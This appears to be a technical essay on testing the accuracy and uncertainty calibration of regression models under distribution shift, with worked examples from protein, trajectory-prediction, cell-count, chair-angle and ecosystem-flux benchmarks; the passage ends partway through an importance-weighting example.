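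The regression data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Physicochemical Properties of Protein Tertiary Structure*, describe 45,730 decoys, which are candidate protein structures. Each decoy has nine inputs, including its total surface area and exposed non-polar area, and the target is a distance between 0 and 21 ångströms. Van der Lende and colleagues rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1, then trained on 80% of the rows and tested on the rest. They also ran the comparison on a classification task, recognising epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings.

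### Five ways to corrupt a table

Each corruption has a severity s, which takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The labels never change.

Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation σs to every value in the table.

Feature masking imitates missing measurements by setting each value to zero with probability s. Because each column has mean 0, a masked value equals the column's average, and nothing in the input marks it as missing.

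Feature scaling multiplies every value by 1 + s, as a badly calibrated sensor might. It destroys no information, since dividing by 1 + s would restore the table.

Feature permutation replaces each value, with probability s, by the value in the same column of another row. Every column keeps its distribution, so checking the columns one at a time will reveal no shift. But the links between columns break, so a row can end up with more exposed non-polar area than total surface area, which is impossible for a real protein. The link to the label also weakens, because the label stays in its original row. With a single input column, permutation leaves both P(X) and P(Y) unchanged and is a pure conditional shift.

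Outlier injection adds or subtracts three standard deviations from each value with probability s, the severity. At a severity of 0.1, the table has occasional gross errors. At 0.8, most of the values are wrong, so "outlier" no longer describes them well.

Corruptions of equal severity can do different amounts of damage, as the example Y = 3X + ε shows. The table gives the squared error of the correct model, N(3x, 1), whose error on clean data is 1. The last column gives the lowest squared error any model could achieve on the corrupted data. The noise row assumes σ = 1, and the outlier row assumes both signs are equally likely.

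| Corruption | Severity 0.1 | Severity 0.8 | Lowest possible at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.09 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Feature masking | 1.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Feature scaling | 1.09 | 6.8 | 1 |
| Feature permutation | 2.8 | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| Outlier injection | 9.1 | 65.8 | 5.5 |

Outliers at the mildest setting do more harm here than noise at the strongest. Noise and scaling produce the same error, but a model that corrected for the scaling could avoid all of the extra error, whereas much of the extra error from noise is unavoidable. With masking, the correct model's mean prediction is already the best available, but its predicted variance is far too small. In a table with nine related columns, a good model could partly reconstruct a masked value from the other eight.

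### Error and calibration on the protein data

Van der Lende and colleagues trained each model five times from scratch and tested every trained model on all the corrupted tables. Each model therefore has 25 values per metric at each severity, from five corruptions and five runs. Unlike the COCO-People trials, these runs include variation from training. But the published box plots pool all 25 values, so a tall box could mean that training was unstable or only that outliers reduce performance more than noise does.

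Their error metric is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted mean and the true output. Their ECE for regression is the average absolute gap between the stated level of a central prediction interval and the share of outputs that fall inside it. An ECE of 0.112 thus means that coverage is off by about 11 percentage points on average. The clean results were:

| Model | MAE (ångströms) | ECE | NLL |
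|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Gaussian process | 3.425 | 0.132 | 3.412 |
| Deep sigma point process | 4.016 | 0.026 | 2.985 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.525 | 0.112 | 3.387 |

As severity increased, error and calibration worsened for both Gaussian process models. The deep Gaussian process began with the lowest MAE but worsened fastest, and its ECE was the highest of the three. The deep sigma point process worsened more slowly. At the higher severities, it had a lower MAE than the deep Gaussian process and kept the lowest ECE at most of them. The ensemble's MAE and ECE hardly changed, with ECE staying near 0.11 and MAE the highest of the three throughout.

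Corruption can raise a model's squared error while lowering its ECE. On the straight line, label noise did this to the overcautious model N(3x, 4), bringing its ECE down to zero, and input noise with a standard deviation of about 0.58 would do the same. Corruption worsens calibration when a model is already well calibrated or overconfident and doesn't widen its predictions enough. The deep Gaussian process was overconfident from the start, which is consistent with its calibration getting worse.

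Separate curves for each corruption would have been more informative. A Gaussian process with the kernel used here normally gives wider predictive intervals far from the training data. Scaling and outliers push inputs away from that data, so they should widen the intervals somewhat. Masking and permutation leave each value within its usual range, so a model could stay confident while its errors grow. The pooled plots don't show whether this happened. Pooling can also hide a change in which model is best. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods for image classification and found that the best ones differed between datasets and types of shift.

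The ensemble's steadiness on the protein data is weak evidence of robustness. If the outputs were spread evenly from 0 to 21, a model that always predicted a normal distribution with mean 10.5 and the matching variance would have an MAE of 5.25 and an NLL of 3.22. The ensemble is worse on both. The real outputs may be spread differently, but other evidence also suggests that this ensemble was unusually weak. *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (2024) reports an RMSE of 4.71 for a deep ensemble on the protein data. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, so the ensemble in the sweep must have had an RMSE of at least 5.525. A model that has learned so little from its inputs has little accuracy to lose when they are corrupted, just as input noise cannot change the scores of the input-blind model.

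This probably explains an inconsistency in the paper. According to the abstract, the ensemble has "superior robustness in both performance and calibration", but in the detailed results the deep sigma point process ranks first on both for the protein data. The ensemble ranks first if robustness means changing little, and the sigma point process does if it means scoring well on corrupted data. In the seizure task, the ensemble ranks first for accuracy under both meanings, since it started with the highest accuracy (97.6%) and stayed highest at every severity.

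### Where the severity scale came from

The five-corruption design has its roots in image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to a standard set of photographs. Each type had five levels of severity. To allow for some types being harder than others, they divided a classifier's total error over the five levels by that of AlexNet, an older network:

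corruption error = Σₛ Eₛ(model) / Σₛ Eₛ(AlexNet)

A second version subtracts each network's clean error E₀ first, so it measures only the decline:

relative corruption error = Σₛ [Eₛ(model) − E₀(model)] / Σₛ [Eₛ(AlexNet) − E₀(AlexNet)]

Averaged over the 15 corruption types, the newer network ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 76.7% and a relative corruption error of 105%. It made fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet, but its error rose slightly more than AlexNet's between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had hardly improved robustness itself.

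*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reused these severities to track calibration alongside accuracy. Both generally got worse as the corruption got stronger. Adjusting a classifier's confidence on clean validation data kept the ECE low under mild corruption but not under severe. Ensembles held up best, which may be why later studies often use them as a baseline. Van der Lende and colleagues adapted this design, including its box plots, to tables.

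Choosing the highest severity on such a scale takes judgement. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, uses these corrupted photographs but leaves out the fifth level because the damage often hides the object to be recognised. In regression, a test at that severity mostly measures the spread of the outputs, because the inputs no longer contain much information about them.

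### Predicting where road users will move

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the two meanings of robustness. Its models predict a vehicle's path over the next few seconds from its recent movements, the road map and the movements of others nearby. The paper re-splits about 45,000 recorded driving scenes instead of corrupting the data. A characterisation function describes each scene, for instance by a number. A splitting function then holds out one end of the resulting distribution as the "unseen" test set and leaves the rest, the "seen" scenes, for training and validation. Each benchmark has only one held-out tail, with no adjustable level of severity.

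They build three benchmarks in this way:

- *BackgroundAgents* counts the road users who don't influence the vehicle, according to human annotators. The 15% of scenes with the most of them form the unseen set, and the testers delete those road users from the scenes. A good model's predictions should not change.
- *EgoSafeShift* scores how relevant each scene is to the vehicle's safety and holds out the top 15%.
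- *Environments* converts each road map into a network, groups similar networks and holds out the most clearly separated groups. These turn out to contain mostly long, straight roads, while the training scenes have more junctions and turns.

*Environments* selects scenes by the map alone, which is part of the input, so it comes close to a pure covariate shift. *EgoSafeShift* may not, because the general definition lets the characterisation function use the whole recording, including the future path that the model has to predict. If the safety score uses that path, the selection depends on the output, and P(Y|X) changes as well.

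A fourth split, *Uniform*, divides the scenes at random. The testers train every model anew for each split, unlike in a sweep with one frozen model.

For an error metric m, the basic quantity is the ratio of a reference model's error to the evaluated model's error on the same type of set, seen or unseen:

ρ = m(reference) / m(model)

A ratio above 1 means that the model does better than the reference. The score for one metric is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

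score = √( ρ_seen · ρ_unseen )

Navarro and colleagues average this over five metrics to score each benchmark, then average those scores over the three benchmarks. The result measures quality when the reference is a naive model that receives only the vehicle's own past path, with no map and no other road users. It measures stability when the reference is the same architecture trained and tested on the uniform split. They want both scores because a weak predictor can degrade little "simply because it had little to lose".

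The following final displacement errors come from *Environments* and from the uniform split. Each model proposes six paths, and the error is the distance in metres from the true end point to the nearest proposed end point.

| | Uniform, seen | Uniform, unseen | *Environments*, seen | *Environments*, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.306 | 2.327 | 2.717 | 2.934 |
| Naive model | 10.561 | 10.692 | 8.042 | 7.676 |

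For Wayformer, a network with 15 million parameters, the two scores on this metric are:

quality = √( 8.042/2.717 · 7.676/2.934 ) = 2.78

stability = √( 2.306/2.717 · 2.327/2.934 ) = 0.82

The naive model's stability is 1.35, so by this measure the shift improved it. Yet Wayformer's error on the unseen roads is less than half the naive model's.

The naive model's score also reveals a weakness of the stability ratio, which compares errors on different scenes. If the new scenes are easier or harder for every model to predict, the ratio changes even when a model fits them as well as before. A partial remedy is to compare Wayformer's advantage over the naive model on the two splits, which was 4.6-fold on the uniform split and 2.8-fold on *Environments*. If the naive model's error is a fair measure of difficulty, Wayformer's stability of 0.82 understates how much it lost.

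Averaging the published scores over the three benchmarks and all five metrics gives:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues describe the two rankings as nearly opposite. The naive model is last on quality and first on stability, and the two best models on quality are the two worst on stability. Five models, each trained once per split, provide only weak evidence of a general trade-off, and the small differences in stability could easily come from chance in training.

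AutoBot shows why stability alone can mislead. One metric in *EgoSafeShift* is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path. AutoBot's rate rises from 2.2% on seen scenes to 3.2% on unseen ones, the largest proportional increase of any model, but it is still the lowest rate on unseen scenes. Wayformer's is 6.6%, worse than the naive model's 5.3%. Wayformer still leads on overall quality because three of the five metrics measure distance from the true path, and it beats the naive model on those by wide margins.

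Stability can also exceed 1 when a model performs worse after the shift. Wayformer scores 1.03 on *EgoSafeShift*, although its final displacement error is 11% higher on the unseen scenes than on the seen ones. Removing the most safety-relevant scenes made the seen set easier than a random one, and because stability is a geometric mean, the gain on the seen set offset the loss on the unseen set. A tester interested only in performance after the shift should look at the unseen ratio separately.

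The quality score also depends on an arbitrary choice, the naive model. Navarro and colleagues note that a simpler reference, such as a vehicle that continues at constant speed, would be easier to interpret but so inaccurate that differences between the better models would be less informative. With a constant prediction as the reference, the scheme would give the deep ensemble on the protein data a stability near 1 and, if the outputs were evenly spread, a clean MAE ratio of 5.25/5.525, or 0.95. These two scores together describe the ensemble better than the word "robust" does.

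### Between and beyond the chosen severities

A handful of severities, or a single held-out tail, may miss the point at which a model fails. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested this with classifiers of handwritten digits, adding noise in ten equal steps. At step four, small networks trained with a method called CAD were correct on 94.1% of images, and those trained with a form of mixup on 93.2%. One step later, accuracy had fallen to 78.7% for CAD and 84.1% for mixup, reversing their order. Good results at high severity may not carry over to low severity either, since training on strongly rotated digits sometimes made networks worse at slightly rotated ones. These results are for classification, but regression models could have similar breaking points, and the protein sweep has no test between severities of 0.2 and 0.4.

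Instead of choosing severities by hand, a tester can search for the most damaging shift. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, fix a subpopulation size, such as 39% of the test set, and estimate the model's loss on the worst subpopulation of that size, while keeping the distribution of chosen variables fixed. They applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, varying how often doctors order a laboratory test but not the mix of patients. The estimated worst case roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at a second hospital, which ordered the test about twice as often. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, instead look for the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to a set level, allowing both changed input values and reweighted examples. The tester still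 has to choose how heavily to penalise each kind of change, and in their experiments this choice affected which training method looked most stable. Weak predictors can also still score well. If only input values may change, no perturbation can raise the loss of a model that ignores its inputs, so it looks perfectly stable as long as its loss on the original data is below the set level. Reweighting does affect such a model, but it can only use examples already in the test set. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn, for example, that emergency-department data can't reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care.

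## Cell counts and chair angles outside the training range

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) test how models handle outputs outside the training range, which reweighting can't show. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, they leave part of the output range out of the training data and check whether 90% prediction intervals still contain 90% of the test outputs.

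The Cells dataset consists of synthetic microscope images, 64 pixels square, with 1 to 200 cells each. The model has to predict the number of cells. The 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 10,000 test images are all drawn at random from one pool, so there is no distribution shift. In a variant called Cells-Tails, the training and validation images have only 51 to 150 cells, while the test images still have 1 to 200. In another variant, Cells-Gap, the training images have fewer than 50 cells or more than 150.

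ChairAngle has the same two variants. Its images show computer-rendered chairs turned by 0 to 90 degrees, and the model must predict the angle. The training set covers angles between 15 and 75 degrees in ChairAngle-Tails, and angles below 30 or above 60 degrees in ChairAngle-Gap.

### A label shift with missing outputs

Gustafsson and colleagues select the images by count or angle alone. Images of 80 cells therefore have the same distribution in training and testing, so this is a label shift. Adding label noise would instead be a conditional shift.

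Tasche's definition of label shift requires a single rule that gives the distribution of inputs for almost every output in training and almost every output in testing. The two ranges of outputs can differ, so Cells-Tails meets the definition, with the image generator as the rule. However, Tasche's further results assume absolute continuity, meaning that any event with probability zero in training also has probability zero in testing. Cells-Tails violates this assumption because its test images include cell counts, such as 180, that have probability zero in training.

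Importance weighting also fails outside the training range. Suppose the counts are spread evenly over each range. A count of 80 then has probability 1/100 in training and 1/200 in testing, so its weight is ½. For a count of 180, the weight would be 1/200 divided by zero. The weights of the training images average ½ instead of 1 because half of the test distribution has no training images.

Cells-Tails therefore tests extrapolation as well as label shift. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X), but it hardly does here, because each picture nearly determines its count. If only one count fits a picture, making that count more common can't change the right answer. A model that had really learned to count cells would stay accurate, so most of the extra error on new counts is avoidable in principle.

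### Five kinds of interval

All the models use ResNet34, a standard image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers called features. The methods differ in how they compute an interval from these features.

- Conformal prediction starts from a network that gives only a point prediction. It collects the absolute errors on the validation images, finds the value q that 90% of them stay below, and returns the prediction ± q for every new image.
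- Quantile regression trains a network to output the 5% and 95% quantiles directly.
- The Gaussian method takes the interval from a network with a Gaussian output.
- The plain ensemble trains five point-prediction networks and uses the variance of their predictions.
- The Gaussian ensemble trains five Gaussian networks. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means.

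Gustafsson and colleagues then calibrate every method on the validation images. They widen or narrow all of a method's intervals by the same amount at each end, so that exactly 90% of the validation outputs fall inside. The validation images have the same restricted range of outputs as the training images, so this step can't correct for the missing outputs. The table gives coverage on the test images, averaged over five models or ensembles.

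| Method | Cells | Cells-Tails | Cells-Gap | ChairAngle | ChairAngle-Tails | ChairAngle-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 91.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 90.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Quantile regression | 90.5% | 52.2% | 64.5% | 90.6% | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| Gaussian | 90.3% | 54.4% | 66.0% | 90.2% | 62.3% | 69.4% |
| Ensemble | 89.9% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 91.0% | 61.2% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian ensemble | 90.1% | 58.7% | 70.7% | 91.0% | 61.7% | 73.1% |

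Without a shift, every method is within about a percentage point of the target. With part of the range missing, none gets above 75%.

### Why the conformal guarantee lapses

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 90%, however bad the network is, if the validation and test examples are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that shuffling the two sets together would not change their joint distribution.

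Suppose there are nine validation images, and q is the largest of their errors. The interval misses a new output only if the new error is larger than q, which makes it the largest of ten. If the ten images are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest error, so the probability of a miss is 1/10.

In Cells-Tails, about half the test images have counts that never occur in validation. If the network's error on those images always exceeds q, coverage is ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0 = 45%. More validation images would not help, because they would only make the estimate of q more precise for the counts that occur in validation.

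The measured coverage is slightly higher, and a simple model of the failure explains most of the difference. Suppose the network never predicts a count outside the training range, and so predicts 150 for any larger count. The conformal intervals in Cells-Tails extend about 7 cells each way, so they would still cover the 7 nearest counts on either side of the range. Those 14 of the 200 counts add 7 percentage points, for a total of 52% against the measured 55.4%. For ChairAngle-Tails, where the intervals extend only about 0.66 degrees each way, the same calculation gives 61.5% against a measured 61.6%. This doesn't prove that the networks' predictions stop at the edge of the range, since any large errors outside it would give similar figures. But if they do, reaching 90% coverage in Cells-Tails would require intervals of ± 40 cells on every image, including the easy ones.

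The methods lose less coverage when the middle of the output range is missing from training than when the tails are. If coverage is 90% for outputs seen in training, we can infer from the table that the methods cover between 39% and 52% of the new counts in Cells-Gap, but only 10% to 27% of those in Cells-Tails. For chairs, they cover 18% to 45% of the new angles in the gap and 4% to 18% of those in the tails. Networks apparently interpolate between familiar outputs better than they extrapolate beyond them, though still far too confidently.

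Gustafsson and colleagues also ran a series of tests from Cells to Cells-Tails, widening the range of test counts at each step while keeping the training range at 51 to 150. Coverage fell at every step. The share of test images with counts outside the training range also rose, from about 21% to 34%, 43% and finally 50%, so coverage would fall steadily even if the model's fit to each image stayed the same, just as it did when markets became more common. The drop in coverage is evidence of a fault in the networks, but its steepness mostly reflects the share of out-of-range images in each test set.

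### Hearts, skin and rooftops

The other six datasets use real images, and in most of them the inputs and outputs change together. The table shows two of the five methods. Each area is a number of labelled pixels.

| Quantity to predict | Training images | Test images | Conformal prediction | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | End of contraction | Just before contraction | 60% | 80% |
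| Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | 71% | 82% |
| Area of buildings from the air | Austin and Chicago | West Tyrol, Austria | 64% | 81% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A collection from another institution | 84% | 55% |
| Wealth of a region from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 87% | 87% |
| Area of a brain tumour | Randomly chosen scans | Other randomly chosen scans | 89% | 87% |

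No method reached 90% coverage on any of these datasets. The Gaussian ensemble had the best coverage on hearts, skin and buildings but the worst on cell nuclei, where the constant-width conformal intervals did best. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain that reversal.

The heart images come closest to the synthetic tests, because the ventricle holds more blood just before it contracts than just after. But this is probably not a strict label shift. A ventricle that holds 80 millilitres before contracting may be healthy, while one that still holds that much afterwards may belong to an enlarged or weak heart. Images with the same volume could therefore look different in training and testing, which would change P(X|Y).

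Gustafsson and colleagues compared the sizes of these shifts using the difference between a network's mean absolute error on validation and test images. Coverage was generally worse where this difference was larger, with cell nuclei as the clear exception. However, the difference measures how much worse the network performs, not how far the data have shifted. Conformal intervals have a fixed width, so larger errors lead almost automatically to lower coverage, which makes the correlation weak evidence about train-test mismatch.

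### Shifts that factorise

Tasche studies a family of shifts in which both marginals can change. Under a factorizable joint shift, the ratio of test to training probability for each pair of input and output is a product of one function of the input and one of the output:

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

Here P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution. If v is constant, the shift is a covariate shift, and if u is constant, it is a label shift. Tasche proves, for numerical as well as categorical outputs, that every factorizable shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round. The new conditional distribution is the old one multiplied by v(y) and rescaled to sum to 1:

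Q(y|x) ∝ v(y) · P(y|x)

The factor v is the same at every input, which limits the shifts that are factorizable. In the training photographs of markets and side streets, the odds of 12 people rather than 2 are 9 to 1 in a market and 1 to 9 in a side street, a ratio of 81. A factorizable shift multiplies both odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 81, as it does under the covariate and label shifts in that example. The conditional shift lowers the probability of 12 people in a market to 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 9, so it is not factorizable.

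Other conditional shifts are. For the straight line Y = 3X + ε, adding 2 to every label gives the ratio:

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = exp(−6x − 2) · exp(2y)

This is a product of the required form, even though the inputs have not changed. A label shift that raises the average output by 20, followed by a covariate shift that moves the inputs back, would give the same result. That would be an unnatural description of the change, so a shift that factorises need not have had two separate causes. Reversing the slope to give Y = −3X + ε produces the ratio exp(−6xy), which doesn't factorise.

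Tasche also gives an algorithm for estimating the new output distribution from unlabelled test inputs. It starts with equal weights on the training outputs. Each round calculates the input distribution that the weights imply under label shift, compares it with the observed one, and adjusts the weights. No round increases the KL divergence between the observed and implied input distributions, though the weights may not converge. The algorithm can't correct for the shift in Cells-Tails, because a count with probability zero in training stays at zero in every round. For the heart images, it would be safe only if the shift were label shift, and Gustafsson and colleagues did not test for that.

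### Declining to answer

A model that can't predict unfamiliar cases might at least detect them. In selective prediction, the model returns an interval only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold, and coverage is calculated only on the images that receive an interval. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the validation images receive one.

Their most successful score uses the network's features. They fit a mixture of four normal distributions to the features of the training images and reject a test image if its features have low density under that mixture. A second score uses the average distance between the test image's features and those of the ten nearest training images. As a baseline, they tried the variance that the Gaussian network predicts.

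On Cells-Tails, the density score raised the Gaussian network's coverage from 54% to 89%, compared with 86% for the distance score and only 69% for the predicted variance. With the density score, the network made predictions for 54% of the images, close to the share with counts inside the training range. It didn't learn to predict counts outside that range, such as 180 cells, but it abstained on most of those images.

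We can roughly estimate the coverage the intervals would have had on the rejected images from the published averages. A useful score should reject images whose intervals usually miss the true value.

| Test data | Coverage, all images | Share answered | Coverage, answered | Coverage, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 54% | 89% | 14% |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 49% | 89% | 44% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
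| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 65% | 91% | 29% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% | 68% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| Buildings | 70% | 65% | 77% | 57% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 91% | 60% | 52% |

For hearts, the score rejects 29% of the images, but the intervals would have contained the true output for 68% of those rejected, a rate barely lower than for the images it accepts. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that the density model may be too simple for real images. Part of the shift may also be in P(Y|X). An image can look ordinary and still have a different output than it would have had in training, and no score based on the inputs alone can detect that.

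*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a related problem in selective classifiers, whose ranking of easy and hard inputs fell further short of perfect as covariate shift became more severe.

### Results since 2023

Newer methods have improved some of these scores without solving the problem. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, adapt Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of one best set. That distribution normally depends only on the training data, but Slavutsky and Blei let it depend on the new input as well, so that predictions can be less certain when the input is unfamiliar. To imitate future shifts, they train on many small random samples of the training data, some of which differ from the whole by chance.

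In one simulation, outputs follow the line y = x with noise that grows with x. Training inputs run from 0 to 0.5, and test inputs from 0 to 1. Slavutsky and Blei's new method had an RMSE of 0.068, compared with 0.081, 0.110 and 0.488 for three earlier methods. If the noise has standard deviation x/10, the lowest RMSE any model could achieve is about 0.058. Slavutsky and Blei also report that only their method captured how the noise grows.

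There is less evidence from real regression data. Slavutsky and Blei used three public datasets, on Boston house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. They grouped the rows of each into two clusters, then trained mostly on one cluster and tested mostly on the other. Their method had the lowest average RMSE on all three datasets, but RMSE doesn't measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

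They did not use the cell and chair images, and their main theoretical result doesn't cover such cases because it applies only when test inputs fall where training inputs occur. Under that condition, with enough random samples, at least one will probably resemble the test inputs. But resampling pictures with 51 to 150 cells can't produce a picture with 180.

Yi and Bessa (2025) reused the benchmark in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*. They train one network for the mean, then a second for the noise variance, and finally a Bayesian network or an ensemble that improves the mean while the variance stays fixed. Their method lowered the NLL from 3.89 to 3.68 on Cells-Gap and from 6.06 to 5.19 on Cells-Tails, compared with an ensemble that learns the mean and variance together. They also report better coverage on the shifted datasets.

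On the chair images, the NLL shows how confident the networks remain. The last row of the table is calculated for an input-blind model, which always predicts a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the training angles. The calculation assumes that the angles are evenly spread.

| Model | ChairAngle | ChairAngle-Gap | ChairAngle-Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, joint training | 0.32 | 5.86 | 93.40 |
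| Ensemble, separate training | 0.09 | 5.36 | 71.10 |
| Natural Gaussian network | 4.70 | 4.69 | 5.07 |
| Input-blind model (calculated) | 4.68 | 4.71 | 4.90 |

Separate training again gives the better ensemble, though on ChairAngle-Tails both ensembles' scores have standard deviations above 30. Both do far worse on that dataset than a model that ignores the image. The natural Gaussian network, a type that Young and colleagues also tested, scores almost exactly as such a model would, so it probably learned almost nothing about angles. It still beats both ensembles on the two shifted datasets.

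Yi and Bessa point out a remaining flaw in their method. Under shift, the model's uncertainty about its predicted mean should rise, while its estimate of the noise in the data should stay the same. Both rose, so the noise estimate includes some of the uncertainty about the mean.

Tables of engineering measurements show the same pattern. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets, with a target of 95% coverage. On unshifted data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the outputs on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. Five of these shifts hold out a range of an input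 rather than of the output, so intervals also fail when the held-out data are not selected by their labels.

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, returns an infinite interval when no finite one can meet the 95% target. It gives more weight to validation errors from inputs that resemble the test data, and it also gives a weight to the new case itself. The interval becomes infinite if the new case has more than 5% of the total weight. On the five datasets where the test inputs lay beyond the training range, this happened for 98% of cases. Lawal and colleagues consider this a legitimate safety response, since the validation data contain no information about errors outside that range.

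The same safeguard doesn't work for a conditional shift. In one of the other two datasets, models train on jet engines with one type of fault and predict the remaining life of engines that may have another. The sensor readings overlap widely, so weighted conformal prediction gives finite intervals even though its guarantee no longer applies.

Tuning on the original data didn't reliably help either. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only data from before the shift, as an engineer would have to. Larger gains on the validation data predicted larger gains on unshifted and mildly shifted test data, but under the hardest shifts the rank correlation between validation and test gains was only 0.04.

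## Ecosystem measurements: separating input shift from conditional shift

Gustafsson and colleagues knew how their training and test images of cells differed because they had chosen which counts to leave out. When a model is applied to a new forest or a later year, several things change at once, and testers have to infer those changes from the data. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a regression benchmark from natural shifts like these and measured the changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) separately.

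The ecosystem data come from eddy-covariance towers, which stand in forests, fields and wetlands and measure the carbon, water and energy that pass between an ecosystem and the air. Most of the towers are in North America and Europe. Scientists train models on the tower data to estimate these exchanges, or fluxes, in places without towers.

The benchmark contains hourly data collected at 207 towers between 2015 and 2022, with a separate prediction task for each of three fluxes. Evapotranspiration is the water that plants, soil and wet surfaces give off. Gross primary productivity is the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis. Net ecosystem exchange is the ecosystem's overall gain or loss of carbon. The 13 inputs are all available worldwide: seven describe weather and sunlight, five come from satellites, and one gives the type of vegetation. Soil and undergrowth also affect the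 fluxes, but global data on them are incomplete or missing.

Fries and colleagues divide the data in three ways:

- *Later years*: models train on 2015 to 2018 and predict 2019 to 2022 at the same towers.
- *Unseen sites*: models predict fluxes at 40 randomly chosen towers after training on the others.
- *Hottest sites*: the 40 test towers are those with the highest average annual temperature.

### Telling training hours from test hours

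Fries and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) changes too. They measure it with a domain classifier, which predicts from the 13 inputs whether an hour belongs to the training or the test set. The classifier is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It learns from half of the data and labels the other half, and the score is its balanced accuracy:

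balanced accuracy = ½ (share of training hours labelled correctly + share of test hours labelled correctly)

Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and so does always choosing the larger set. The best possible value depends on how much the two input distributions overlap. Suppose every photograph shows either a market or a side street, and the share of markets rises from 20% in training to 60% in testing. The best rule labels every market "test" and every side street "training". It is right for 80% of the training photographs and 60% of the test photographs, so its balanced accuracy is 70%.

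In the benchmark, balanced accuracy was lowest for later years, higher for unseen sites and highest for the hottest sites, as one would expect. But it reaches 100% once the training and test inputs no longer overlap, so it can't distinguish test towers slightly hotter than any in training from much hotter ones. The inputs that differ most may also matter little for the flux, as Fries and colleagues acknowledge.

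The classifier may also learn to recognise individual towers. One input, the maximum possible sunlight, depends on latitude, date and time of day, and combined with the vegetation type it could nearly identify a tower. The random halves appear to divide hours rather than whole towers, so the classifier could learn which towers belong to the test set, even if those towers were typical of the whole network. It can't do this for later years, where the same towers appear in both sets. Part of the increase from later years to unseen sites may reflect the identity of the towers more than any difference in their environment.

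### Reweighting the test hours

Measuring conditional shift is harder because the inputs have to be held constant. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that an ordinary test on inputs and outputs together may detect a difference only because the inputs differ. Fries and colleagues instead use importance weighting, which weights each test hour so that the weighted test inputs match the training inputs. If P(Y|X) has not changed, a frozen model should then have the same average error on both sets.

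The weights come from the domain classifier. Let p(x) be the density of training inputs, q(x) the density of test inputs, and α the share of test hours in the pooled data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an hour with inputs x comes from the test set is:

s(x) = αq(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)]

The probability that it comes from the training set, 1 − s(x), has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other leaves:

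(1 − s(x)) / s(x) = [(1 − α)/α] · p(x)/q(x)

So (1 − s)/s equals the density ratio p/q times a constant. Multiplying the test density q by p/q gives the training density p, which is exactly the match required. The constant cancels because the weighted error is divided by the sum of the weights:

weighted squared error = Σ w(x)(f(x) − y)² / Σ w(x), with w = (1 − s)/s

Here is an invented example with four test hours:

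| Test hour | s | (1 − s)/s | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.20 | 4 | 1 |
| Mild | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Warm | 0.80 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Hot | 0.95 | 0.05, set to 0 | 10 |

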